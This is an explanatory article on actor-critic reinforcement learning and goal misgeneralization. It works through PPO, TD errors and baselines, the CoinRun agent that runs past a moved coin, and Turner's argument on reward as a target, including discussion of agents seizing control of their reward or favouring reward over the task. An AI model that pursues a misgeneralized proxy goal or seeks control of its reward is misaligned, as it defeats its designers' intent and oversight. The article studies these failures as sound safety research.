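# When an actor-critic agent's value estimates and its policy's goal come apart

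## Actors, critics and the goals that behaviour reveals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* describes the field in similar terms. Many agents have two learned parts. The actor, or policy, chooses the actions, and the critic, or value head, predicts how much reward is still to come. The review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes this actor-critic division as the basis of many algorithms that use deep neural networks.

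The policy can seek out different situations from those the critic rates highest, even though both learn from the same rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. In later tests the agent kept running to the right, while its critic gave the highest estimates to positions beside the end wall. Neither the policy nor the critic followed the coin. Such gaps interest AI safety researchers because a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that breaks down, and a critic that still tracked the right goal might help reveal the problem.

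### Returns and values

That experiment used CoinRun, an arcade-like game from the Procgen suite, which generates new levels by program. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the only reward, 10. An episode is one play of a level. At each time step t, the agent is in a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t, which in CoinRun is nearly always zero. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

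The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a worked example with γ = 0.99. A final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The CoinRun experiments used γ = 0.999, which discounts later rewards only slightly, so a coin 100 steps away still contributes about 9.05 of its 10 points.

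A value is an expected return, and there are two kinds that are easy to confuse. The on-policy value of a state is the return to expect if the agent goes on acting by its present policy:

V^π(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s, π]

The optimal value is the return to expect under the best possible policy:

V*(s) = max_π V^π(s)

Suppose the coin lies ten steps behind the character, and the policy never turns back. Then V* is about 9.9, because an optimal policy would fetch the coin, while V^π is zero, because this policy never reaches it. Both values are correct for the true reward. An actor-critic agent's critic estimates the on-policy value, V^π, and *A Survey of Optimization Methods from a Machine Learning Perspective* (2019) accordingly describes the critic's task as prediction and the actor's as control.

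Two further quantities connect the critic to the actor. The temporal-difference (TD) error compares the critic's estimate for one state with what the next step brings:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here V without a superscript is the critic's own estimate, which may be wrong. If the critic's output is 6 in one state and 7 in the next, with no reward in between and γ = 0.999, the TD error is about +0.99: things went better than the first estimate implied. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, and then following the policy as usual, minus the on-policy value of the state:

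A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

where Q^π(s, a) stands for the first of those two terms. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, explain it as a measure of whether an action is better or worse than "the policy's default behavior". They also show how the two quantities relate. If the critic's estimates equal V^π exactly, the TD error is on average the advantage of the action just taken. If they do not, the TD error is a biased guide.

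An advantage is therefore relative to the current policy. Running right can have a positive advantage simply because the policy's actions are worse on average.

### One round of training

Most experiments on how an actor's goal and its critic's value estimates can differ use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. A round of PPO has three steps.

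1. Collect. The current policy plays many copies of the game in parallel for a fixed number of steps, 256 in the CoinRun experiments. The computer records states, actions and rewards. A segment may stop in the middle of an episode.
2. Score. For every action in the record the algorithm estimates the advantage, usually by adding up the TD errors from that step onwards with shrinking weights. Where a segment stops early, the critic's estimate for the last state stands in for the rewards that the agent has not yet collected.
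3. Update. The algorithm makes actions with a positive estimated advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less probable. It also moves the critic's estimates towards target values that it works out from the same record. After a few passes over the data (three in CoinRun), the new policy starts the next round.

PPO extends older methods by limiting the third step, most often through clipping. In a common setting, the training objective stops improving once the probability of a well-scored action has risen to 1.2 times its old value, or that of a badly scored one has fallen to 0.8 times, which removes the incentive to change that probability further. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no restraint on the update.

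This procedure uses the critic's output to compute the advantage estimates and the critic's own training error, but not to choose actions, either during training or afterwards. Deleting the value head from a trained PPO agent would therefore not change how it plays. In the CoinRun agents, the actor and critic share a torso, the layers that turn the picture into features. Deleting the value head leaves that torso in place, along with whatever the critic's training contributed to it. So when the agent meets a new kind of level, no mechanism compares the policy's choices with the critic's estimates, and any conflict between them has no effect on the game.

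### A goal that fits the training and fails the test

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so running to the end of the level also meant reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still cleared the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

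Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" for the reward on which the designers trained the agent, which in CoinRun is for reaching the coin. The behavioural objective is the reward that the agent appears to be optimizing, here something like getting as far right as possible. Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent in a new environment keeps acting capably but earns little of the intended reward, because its behavioural objective differs from the intended one. A proxy is anything that correlates with the intended objective in training but may not do so elsewhere. A CoinRun level has several, such as moving right, touching the end wall or getting far from the start. A proxy is a feature of the environment, and it becomes a behavioural objective only if some policy acts as though it were the goal.

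Langosco and colleagues list the existence of a proxy as a necessary condition for the failure, together with training levels varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over, but they say these two conditions are not sufficient. When a proxy and the intended objective earn the same reward on every training level, the rewards don't determine which one the policy acquires. That depends on which one the network and training method learn more readily.

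Goal misgeneralization differs from two similar failures. In the first, the agent loses its competence in the new setting. Langosco, Koch and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with a CoinRun agent whose image they corrupted by changing the contrast. They class the result as a failure of capability, which is little evidence about the agent's goals. In the second, the designers wrote the wrong reward, so the agent scores well while behaving badly. An agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly on a correct reward.

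An agent that pursues the wrong goal can score worse than one that does nothing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it around the obstacles just as skilfully and was repeatedly penalised, even though it could observe its past rewards. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a score of 0 or 1.

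### Ascribing a goal from behaviour alone

Saying that the CoinRun policy has the goal of moving right summarizes what it does across many levels. The summary is useful because an observer can use it to predict where the character will go in a level that neither the observer nor the policy has seen before. Two groups have tried to make this idea of a goal precise.

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded path τ. Under one, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function R. Under the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that links observations to actions without reference to any goal:

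p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The weights η represent how plausible each reward function or device was beforehand. On this definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The same calculation gives the probability that each candidate reward is the policy's behavioural objective.

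The researchers tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led straight to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being agent-like, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered randomly until they reached a memorized route. This is a modest check, because the researchers scripted the paths instead of taking them from trained networks, and the candidate goals were single squares. They concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that useful prior weights are hard to define. For CoinRun, the label "move right" is based on a hypothesis and on tests designed to challenge it.

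Shah and colleagues use a looser criterion: a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, without further tuning. Unlike the other definition, theirs also requires the model to be capable, in the new setting, of doing what the designers intended. If an agent could not have reached the displaced coin anyway, they would count this as a failure of capability.

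Neither definition requires an inner plan. Shah and colleagues state that the model need not contain a representation of its goal or any desire to pursue it. In one experiment, they prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions containing two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question first, whether or not Gopher was planning anything. Langosco and colleagues likewise state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, the hypothesized process in which a trained network itself searches for ways to achieve some inner objective. Their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

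Behaviour often fits more than one goal. If every level ends in a solid wall, an agent whose goal is to move right behaves the same way as one whose goal is to reach the wall. The best description of an agent's goal may also be complicated. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on short episodes in which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. In longer episodes, once the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields and so collected fewer of the apples that earned reward. But it pursued shields less single-mindedly than an agent with no interest in apples would have, and they place its goal somewhere in the middle of a range.

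### Critic and policy, right and wrong

A critic takes no actions, so it has no behavioural objective in this sense. The evidence about what it tracks comes from critic readings, which are value estimates that a researcher takes on chosen states. For example, the researcher can move the coin, leave the rest of the image unchanged, and see whether the estimate changes. In what follows, a critic is right if its estimates follow the intended reward. This can be hard to judge because a correct on-policy estimate also depends on what the policy will do. If a player has passed the coin and never turns back, the coin should add nothing to the estimate.

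Put the coin in the middle of a CoinRun level, then, and let the policy run past it. Three cases are possible.

The critic can be right while the policy is wrong. In CoinRun, for example, the critic's value estimates would respond to the coin wherever it was, but the character would keep running regardless. The critic would then hold information about the intended objective that the agent's behaviour does not show. Langosco and colleagues note that a policy could misgeneralize in this way even if the critic had learned the true value function, but their CoinRun agent is not an example of this.

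**The critic and the policy are wrong in the same way.** The critic's value estimates rise steadily towards the right, with or without a coin, and the character runs right. The two agree perfectly, but an observer would be mistaken to find that reassuring.

Langosco and colleagues describe the policy and critic of their CoinRun agent as both wrong, in different ways. When they made the end wall passable, the character ran through it and kept going, while the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. The mismatch shows that the two parts learned different things, but correcting the policy to match the critic would only have produced an agent that stops at the wall.

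## Why the critic and the policy learn from different signals

The CoinRun agent's policy and critic trained on the same episodes through the same torso, but learned to follow different features of a level. Actor-critic methods allow this because they update the two parts by different rules. In the 1990s, most reinforcement learning relied on a value function alone. The agent took whichever action had the highest estimated value, so there was no separate policy that could differ from the values. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) gave the policy its own parameters, independent of the value function. One reason was that, under the older approach, an arbitrarily small change in one estimate could switch the agent from one action to another.

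Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) presented actor-critic methods as a way to combine two incomplete approaches. Actor-only methods improve the policy directly, but they rely on noisy estimates that they make afresh each time the policy changes. Critic-only methods may approximate the value function well without guaranteeing a good policy. In the combined design that Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2007) describe in *Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms*, temporal-difference learning estimates the critic's parameters, and stochastic gradient steps update the policy's.

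### The two updates

The critic learns by regression. For each state in the record of play, the algorithm works out a target value V̂_t and changes the critic's parameters, φ, to shrink the squared difference between the target and the critic's output:

φ ← φ + α (V̂_t − V_φ(s_t)) ∇_φ V_φ(s_t)

The gradient ∇_φ V_φ(s_t) is the direction in parameter space that raises the critic's output fastest, and α is a small step size. The target can be the full return the agent collected from s_t onward, or a bootstrapped target, r_t + γV(s_{t+1}), which adds the critic's discounted estimate for the next state to one real reward. PPO usually mixes the two. In every case, each visited state provides a training example with a numerical target.

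The actor's parameters, θ, change by another rule:

θ ← θ + β Â_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

Here Â_t is the estimated advantage of the action that the agent took, and β is another step size. The update changes the log-probability of that action in proportion to Â_t. The probabilities in a state add up to 1, so the total probability of the other actions moves the opposite way. Schulman and colleagues note that standard policy-gradient methods make one such update per sample. On PPO's first pass over a batch, before the policy has changed, the clipped objective has the gradient shown above.

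The actor's update rule only makes the sampled action more or less likely. It contains no target value, so a policy can become excellent without representing how much future reward to expect.

### A corridor with a coin at the end

A small example shows how much the two parts' tasks can differ. Ten cells lie in a row. The agent starts at cell 3 and steps left or right, and entering cell 10 earns a coin worth 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to step right everywhere, and under that policy the correct values are:

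| Cell | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | right | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| Value | 5.31 | 5.90 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

An actor with one parameter can solve this task. Its parameter θ sets the probability p of stepping right, which is the same in every cell. As θ rises, p approaches 1, and the policy approaches the optimum without any information about position. A critic with one parameter has to output the same number in every cell. The number that minimizes squared error is 7.45, which is 2.14 too high at cell 3 and 2.55 too low at cell 9. To fit all seven values, the critic needs a feature that distinguishes the cells.

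The corridor is an extreme case of a common pattern. *Policy Gradient Methods* (Peters and Bagnell) notes that an optimal policy often takes significantly fewer parameters to represent than its value function. In other tasks, features that are ideal for the critic are useless for the actor. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Correct decisions earn more than mistakes, and accepting a defective part ends the episode early. The actor's smallest sufficient set of features has just two states, "accept" and "reject". The critic's has a separate state for every possible value, which depends on how many parts remain. A sound part and a defective part can have the same value, so an agent that received only the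 critic's features could not tell them apart, and its best policy would be to reject everything to keep the episode going.

The two learning signals also fade at different times. If θ is the log-odds of stepping right, the average actor update in a cell is

p(1 − p) [Q(s, right) − Q(s, left)]

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5, about 0.01 when p = 0.99, and zero when p = 1. In cell 5, stepping right is eventually worth about 1.25 more than stepping left, so at p = 0.99 the average push is only about 0.012. Once the policy is nearly deterministic, further episodes barely change it. A critic that still outputs 7.45 everywhere has large errors on those same episodes, so it keeps learning from them.

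By then, nothing in the actor's training has distinguished "go right" from "go to the end" or "go to the coin", because all three lead to the same action in every cell it visits. If someone moved the coin to cell 1, this actor would still step right. The settled policy also stops visiting cells 1 and 2. Their correct values are 4.30 and 4.78, but the recent data contains no examples from them, so the critic's outputs there depend on older data and on how its network extrapolates.

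### A baseline that cancels out

The critic's output appears in the actor's update through Â_t, so it might seem that a mistaken critic must teach a mistaken policy. With full returns, this is not the case. The estimated advantage is then the return minus the critic's estimate for the present state, G_t − V(s_t), and the estimate serves as a baseline: a reference level for judging the return. Because the baseline is the same whichever action the agent takes, its average contribution to the update is

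V(s) Σ_a π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = V(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = V(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π ∇ log π = ∇π. The second holds because the action probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This leaves the average of G_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t), which does not contain the critic.

Suppose that the policy steps left or right with equal probability, and that right leads to a return of 10 and left to a return of 4. With one log-odds parameter, the sampled updates for three different baselines are:

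| Baseline | Update after right | Update after left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.0 | −2.0 | +1.5 |
| 7 (correct) | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 100 | −45.0 | +48.0 | +1.5 |

Even a badly wrong baseline of 100 gives the same average push towards the right as the correct one. But the individual updates are about thirty times as large and point in opposite directions, so a small batch could easily move the policy the wrong way. An accurate critic speeds up learning by removing this noise. Sutton and colleagues note that the choice of baseline can greatly affect the variance without affecting their theorems, and that REINFORCE, an earlier policy-gradient method without a learned value function, learns much more slowly. Schulman and colleagues, in their work on generalized advantage estimation, prove a broader version of the baseline result, in which the baseline may depend on anything that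 happened before the action.

This result applies to the average update for a given policy. A noisier critic can still change the course of training. The clipping in PPO's later passes treats positive and negative advantages differently, so the cancellation is no longer exact there. When the actor and critic share a torso, the critic's regression also changes features that the policy uses. But none of these effects rewards the policy for reaching states that the critic rates highly.

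Sutton and colleagues also considered critics that score actions. They found that the actor's update is correct only if such a critic gets the relative values of the actions right within each state. The absolute level of the values and their variation between states do not matter. The critic in PPO outputs a single value per state, so it learns this level and variation, which the actor does not need.

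Konda and Tsitsiklis used geometry to reach a related conclusion. The actor's parameters determine the dimensions of a small space, and the actor's gradient depends on the action values only through their projection onto that space. A critic that learned this projection would therefore be as useful to the actor as one that learned every action value exactly. The corridor's actor has one parameter, so the projection reduces to a single number, which is enough to compute its gradient without all seven values in the table. That number measures how much better moving right is than moving left, averaged over the agent's visits.

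### How the critic's errors reach the policy

Full returns are noisy, because they include the effects of every later action and accident. Most implementations of PPO therefore shorten them by bootstrapping. Schulman and colleagues define the generalized advantage estimate as a weighted sum of TD errors:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the critic's estimates for later states cancel, leaving the full return minus the baseline. At λ = 0, only the first TD error remains, so the advantage estimate relies on one reward and the critic's value estimate for the next state. Intermediate settings of λ trade noise against bias.

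The bias is easiest to see by writing e(s) for the critic's error, V(s) − V^π(s). Substituting this into the sum gives the average estimate for an action:

E[Â_t | s_t, a_t] = A^π(s_t, a_t) − e(s_t) + γ(1 − λ) Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l E[e(s_{t+l+1}) | s_t, a_t]

The error at the present state, e(s_t), is the same for every action, so it drops out as before. Errors at later states remain because different actions lead to different states. They are multiplied by a factor of 1 − λ, which is zero only for full returns.

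Suppose the policy in the corridor is nearly settled and the critic is right everywhere except at cell 4, which it overrates by 3. In cell 5, the true advantage of stepping left is −1.25. At λ = 0, the estimated advantage is 0.9 × 8.90 − 6.56 = +1.45, so the update makes the wrong action more likely. At λ = 0.95, the estimate is about −1.11, so the update makes that action less likely, but by less than it should. At λ = 1, the critic's error at cell 4 doesn't affect the estimate.

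A critic's error matters more when it extends over many states. With CoinRun's discount factor of 0.999 and λ = 0.95, if the critic overrates only the next state, that error has a weight of about 5%. If it overrates every later state on a long route by the same amount, the weights add up to about 98%. A high λ gives little protection against a critic that consistently overrates one part of an environment.

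Schulman and colleagues regard bias as worse than noise. More samples average out noise, but biased updates may fail to converge, or may converge to a policy that isn't even a local optimum. Even so, they found that the best values of λ were well below the best γ in practice, probably because a reasonably accurate critic introduces little bias.

Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, also state that the critic's estimate must become accurate, at least in the long run, for their scheme to converge. They ensure this by updating the actor more and more slowly relative to the critic, so that the policy changes little while the critic's estimate catches up. With full returns, the policy's true gradient repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. With bootstrapping, the guarantee is weaker, because the gradient repeatedly falls below a chosen tolerance only if λ is close enough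 to 1 for that tolerance. These proofs apply to critics that are linear in their features, so they don't cover the deep networks in CoinRun agents.

Errors on the agent's usual path tend to correct themselves. If an overestimate at cell 4 leads the policy back there, the agent collects returns from cell 4, and the critic's regression lowers the estimate. A critic can also influence which states the agent visits. Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents in which the actor and critic had separate networks, so the estimated advantages were the only link between them. Adding a learning objective to the critic still changed the data that the policy collected, and usually worsened performance. The critic therefore affects the policy during training, through updates on states that the agent visits.

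### What the actor optimizes

PPO trains its actor to increase an estimate of expected return, which the critic helps compute. The common shorthand that the actor "optimizes" the critic is therefore wrong for PPO and similar methods. It is close to the truth for methods that use value estimates to choose actions or that update the actor by following the gradient of those estimates directly.

In the corridor, a policy that maximized the critic's output would go to cell 9, where the value is 10, and then avoid the coin, since collecting it ends the episode and leaves nothing more to predict. It would step back and forth between cells 8 and 9 for as long as possible. The actor's update rule discourages this. With an accurate critic, stepping from cell 9 back to 8 produces a TD error of 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9, which gives the retreat a negative advantage. Stepping into cell 10 produces a TD error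 of 10 − 10 = 0, because the critic already predicted the coin.

Moving to a state with a higher value estimate isn't enough to get credit either, because a settled policy gets credit only when it does better than the critic predicted. For example, the step from cell 5 to cell 6 raises the estimate from 6.56 to 7.29, but its TD error is 0.9 × 7.29 − 6.56, which is zero.

Schulman and colleagues explain this through reward shaping, the practice of adding artificial rewards to guide learning. One can read each TD error as the real reward plus a bonus, γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), for moving to a state with a higher estimate. When the agent leaves that state, the next bonus subtracts the same estimate. Over a whole episode at λ = 1, the bonuses cancel except for the baseline at the start. This holds for any function of the state in place of V, including a badly wrong one. With λ below 1, the later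 deductions carry less weight than the earlier bonuses, which is another way to describe the bias in the previous section's formula for a bootstrapped estimate.

Even in the states it covers, training doesn't generally reinforce a policy for moving to states that the critic values more highly, and in states outside training, nothing could. The critic's estimate affects the actor only through the actor's update, as part of the number that multiplies ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) for an action the agent has already taken in a state it has already visited. In a new kind of level, the policy's choice depends on how the actor's parameters generalize, and the value estimate depends on how the critic's do. The two may still agree, since the actor and critic trained on the same data and may share most of a network, but agreement on the training levels doesn't guarantee agreement on new ones. The CoinRun policy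 that ran through the permeable wall violated no condition that PPO had imposed.

### Reward as a signal and reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a policy that doesn't optimize the critic shouldn't be expected to pursue the reward that the critic predicts either. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. He argues that training does not generally produce such agents, however much reward the trained agents earn.

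Turner argues that reward affects the size and sign of the actor's updates, and so makes some actions more likely in some situations, but does not give the actor a desire for reward. He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen whatever processing leads the robot to recognize trash and pick it up. If the robot later becomes capable enough to understand what the button does, it still has no trained tendency to press the button itself, because pressing it played no part in the decisions that training strengthened.

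Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours earning reward. He compares this with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing animals whose aim is genetic fitness. He also argues that theorems about convergence to the optimal policy don't settle the matter, because they assume that the agent explores far more than any real agent could. He adds that an agent that already cares about clearing trash has a reason to avoid rewarding itself for something else, because the new updates might change what it cares about.

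Turner has since narrowed these claims. In a 2023 note, he restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, in which the agent does not plan with a learned model of its environment. In November 2022, he withdrew the general statement that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. That statement was too strong because the actor's update rule makes an action more probable through whichever parameters have the most influence, and these need not be the ones that produced the action. He also accepts that reward can become a goal, and expects capable agents to value it somewhat, as a secondary motive.

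In the discussion below the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies that gradient descent selects for policies that earn a lot of reward. He argues that for a system that understands the world well, "choose actions that I expect to lead to reward" will tend to earn more than "try to complete the task", so training should favour it over time. An agent would learn to pursue the task instead only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition.

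Other participants disputed how strong the condition has to be. Steve Byrnes suggested that an agent might come to value the task early in training, while reward and task still coincide. If it was sophisticated enough, it could then deliberately avoid situations where they differ, as people avoid addictive drugs so they don't become addicted. He would still have softened Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily". Richard Ngo added that incomplete exploration could have a similar effect without deliberate avoidance. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible where reward and task differ only in rare cases, such as an agent seizing control of its reward, but less so where small differences are everywhere. For example, an agent that learns from human ratings can almost always earn slightly more reward by predicting what the raters will like. Byrnes answered that other pressures in training,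 such as regularization, which penalizes some solutions regardless of reward, could still favour a policy that earns slightly less.

The actor's update partly supports both sides. In the corridor, as in CoinRun's training levels, reward cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions. Once training includes states where pursuing reward yields more reward than pursuing the task, the difference appears in the advantages and pushes the policy towards pursuing reward, as Christiano expects. How far the policy shifts depends on how often those states occur, how large the difference is, and whether the policy is still uncertain enough that p(1 − p) is not negligible.

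A researcher who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper on mesa-optimization, considered the argument correct but old. The researcher said that the paper already made the main point, and that calling reward an "objective" was only a choice of words. Turner thought the word had led people to reason badly about what trained agents would want.

A policy can earn high reward without representing reward at all, but a critic is trained to predict the return, and its loss is high when it fails to. This gives some reason to look in the critic for information about reward that the policy lacks. The reason is limited because the training target specifies only what number to output, not which features of the scene should produce it.

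### When a value function judges proposals

The value function has more influence in agents that plan, because it scores possible plans before the agent acts. Some participants in alignment forums have argued that such an agent can still come to pursue something other than what its value function tracks. Suppose one learned part of the agent proposes plans and predicts their consequences, while a simpler value function scores the plans and tracks the intended reward in training. The proposer models complicated plans better than the value function does. Over time, the value function may learn that plans the proposer predicts will "achieve the goal" usually lead to high reward, and begin to score them highly for that reason. The proposer's own representation of the goal then largely determines what the agent does. In a new environment, that representation could differ from the intended reward,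 and the value function would keep scoring the proposer's plans highly, at least until lower-than-expected rewards reduced the scores.

The main objection is that the value function also evaluates the proposer's judgments. It scores a thought such as "this plan serves my goals" as it does any other thought, based on the rewards that followed similar thoughts in the past. On this view, it is wrong to describe the proposer as a second agent with its own aims, because its influence comes entirely from the value function. If the agent pursued a bad plan, the fault would lie in how the value function generalizes.

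Under both descriptions, a value function can be accurate in training and still rate the wrong plans highly elsewhere. The descriptions differ on where an engineer should look for the fault. Each side argues from hypothetical agents and offers no measurements of trained ones.

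## Whether a critic learns the true reward when a proxy predicts it equally well

The CoinRun critic may not have learned to base its value estimates on the coin, even though the returns it trained on came only from the coin. The coin lay beside the end wall in every training level, so the distance to the wall predicted the return just as well.

In the ten-cell corridor, when the policy always steps right, the correct value of a cell is 10 × 0.9^(d − 1), where d is the number of steps to the coin. One critic could compute d by locating the coin, and another by locating the last cell. While the coin stays in cell 10, the two distances are equal in every state, so both critics output the seven correct values and have zero loss. Any weighted average of their outputs also has zero loss.

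The critics differ only when the coin is not at the end of the corridor. If someone moves the coin to cell 1 while the agent stands in cell 9, the coin-based critic outputs 4.78 and the wall-based critic outputs 10. A policy that keeps stepping right would collect nothing, and a third critic could output 0 here and still fit the training data perfectly.

Langosco and colleagues describe the relation between states and reward in CoinRun as underspecified. They compare it with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers a reward function from behaviour and several functions may explain that behaviour equally well. Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the coin is at the end of every one.

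### What settles the choice

As with the policy's goal, what the critic learns depends on which feature is easier to learn. Suppose a critic adds up a coin signal and a wall signal, each multiplied by a learned weight that starts at zero. The signals rise and fall together in training, but the wall signal is three times as strong, perhaps because the wall fills more of the image. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the wall's weight grows three times as fast. That weight also multiplies an input three times as large, so the wall supplies nine-tenths of the estimate. If the coin later disappears and the wall remains, the estimate falls by only a tenth.

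In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's availability (how easily a network can extract it) from its predictivity (how reliably it indicates the correct label). They found that classifiers can rely too heavily on an available feature at the expense of a more predictive one.

When two features both predict the label perfectly, a network can rely entirely on one of them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment from 2020 in which each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The trained networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks, regularization and adversarial training made no difference. The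 2026 paper reports that networks do use the photographs when features are extracted in a different way, so the preference also depends on the method.

It is less clear why networks learn simpler features over more complex ones. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about CoinRun and similar tests, suggests that a simple goal constrains fewer of a network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce the same behaviour and training is more likely to find one of them. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more, but neither the post nor the commenter tested these explanations.

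Chance also affects which goal an agent learns. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 PPO agents in a small maze. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line under the same reward and procedure, differing only in the random seed that set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem after training, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most still navigated well. Digital images represent yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either colour channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of the difference between agents to which channel each agent arbitrarily came to use. Their results concern policies, but a critic trained on the same images faces the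 same ambiguity.

### Why temporal-difference learning does not escape

A TD error measures whether the critic's estimates are consistent with one another along the agent's path. The coin-based and wall-based critics output the same correct values on that path, so all their TD errors are zero and further training on the same episodes doesn't change either critic.

Bootstrapping can even add ambiguity. The Bellman equation requires each value to equal the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent moves from one state to another and all rewards are zero, so both states are worth zero. If the data contain only that step and the discount factor is 0.9, a critic that outputs 9 for the first state and 10 for the second satisfies the equation exactly, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.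 Infinitely many other wrong value functions also fit the data.

A critic can also come close to satisfying this equation when its value estimates are far off. If it overrates every state by 1 and γ = 0.99, the two sides differ by only 0.01, because the overestimates nearly cancel. A low TD loss is therefore weak evidence that a critic is accurate, even on the states it trained on.

TD learning affects how a critic generalizes. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lyle, Rowland and colleagues analysed how quickly TD learning corrects different components of a value function. Components that change sharply from one state to the next converge faster than smooth ones. In their simplest model, the sharpest possible component converges 19 times as fast as the smoothest when γ = 0.9. Learning from full returns corrects all components at the same rate.

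In one set of experiments on tasks with frequent rewards, networks trained by temporal difference (TD) learning generalized less between states than randomly initialized networks did. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) also found that TD learning tends to produce networks that generalize too little. A critic with this weakness may apply less of what it learned to a new level, which would make its value estimates there less reliable, but this gives no reason to expect that it learned to value the coin rather than the wall.

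### A coin behind the start in 2% of episodes

The critic's prospects improve once the coin and the end of the corridor sometimes come apart. Suppose the coin lies in cell 1 in 2% of episodes, behind the agent's start in cell 3, and that reaching either end finishes the episode. The policy has already settled on stepping right. From cell 9, it collects 10 in 98% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Three possible critics compare as follows at cell 9:

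| Critic | Output with coin in cell 10 | Output with coin in cell 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.00 |
| Best critic that ignores the coin | 9.8 | 9.8 | 1.96 |
| Critic that uses the coin's position | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The critic can remove its error completely if it has information about the coin, but can barely reduce it otherwise. Over the seven cells on the agent's path, ignoring the coin adds about 1.1 to the average squared error, while ignoring the agent's position adds about 2.4. Representing the coin therefore reduces the critic's error nearly half as much as representing position does, even though the coincidence fails in only one episode in fifty.

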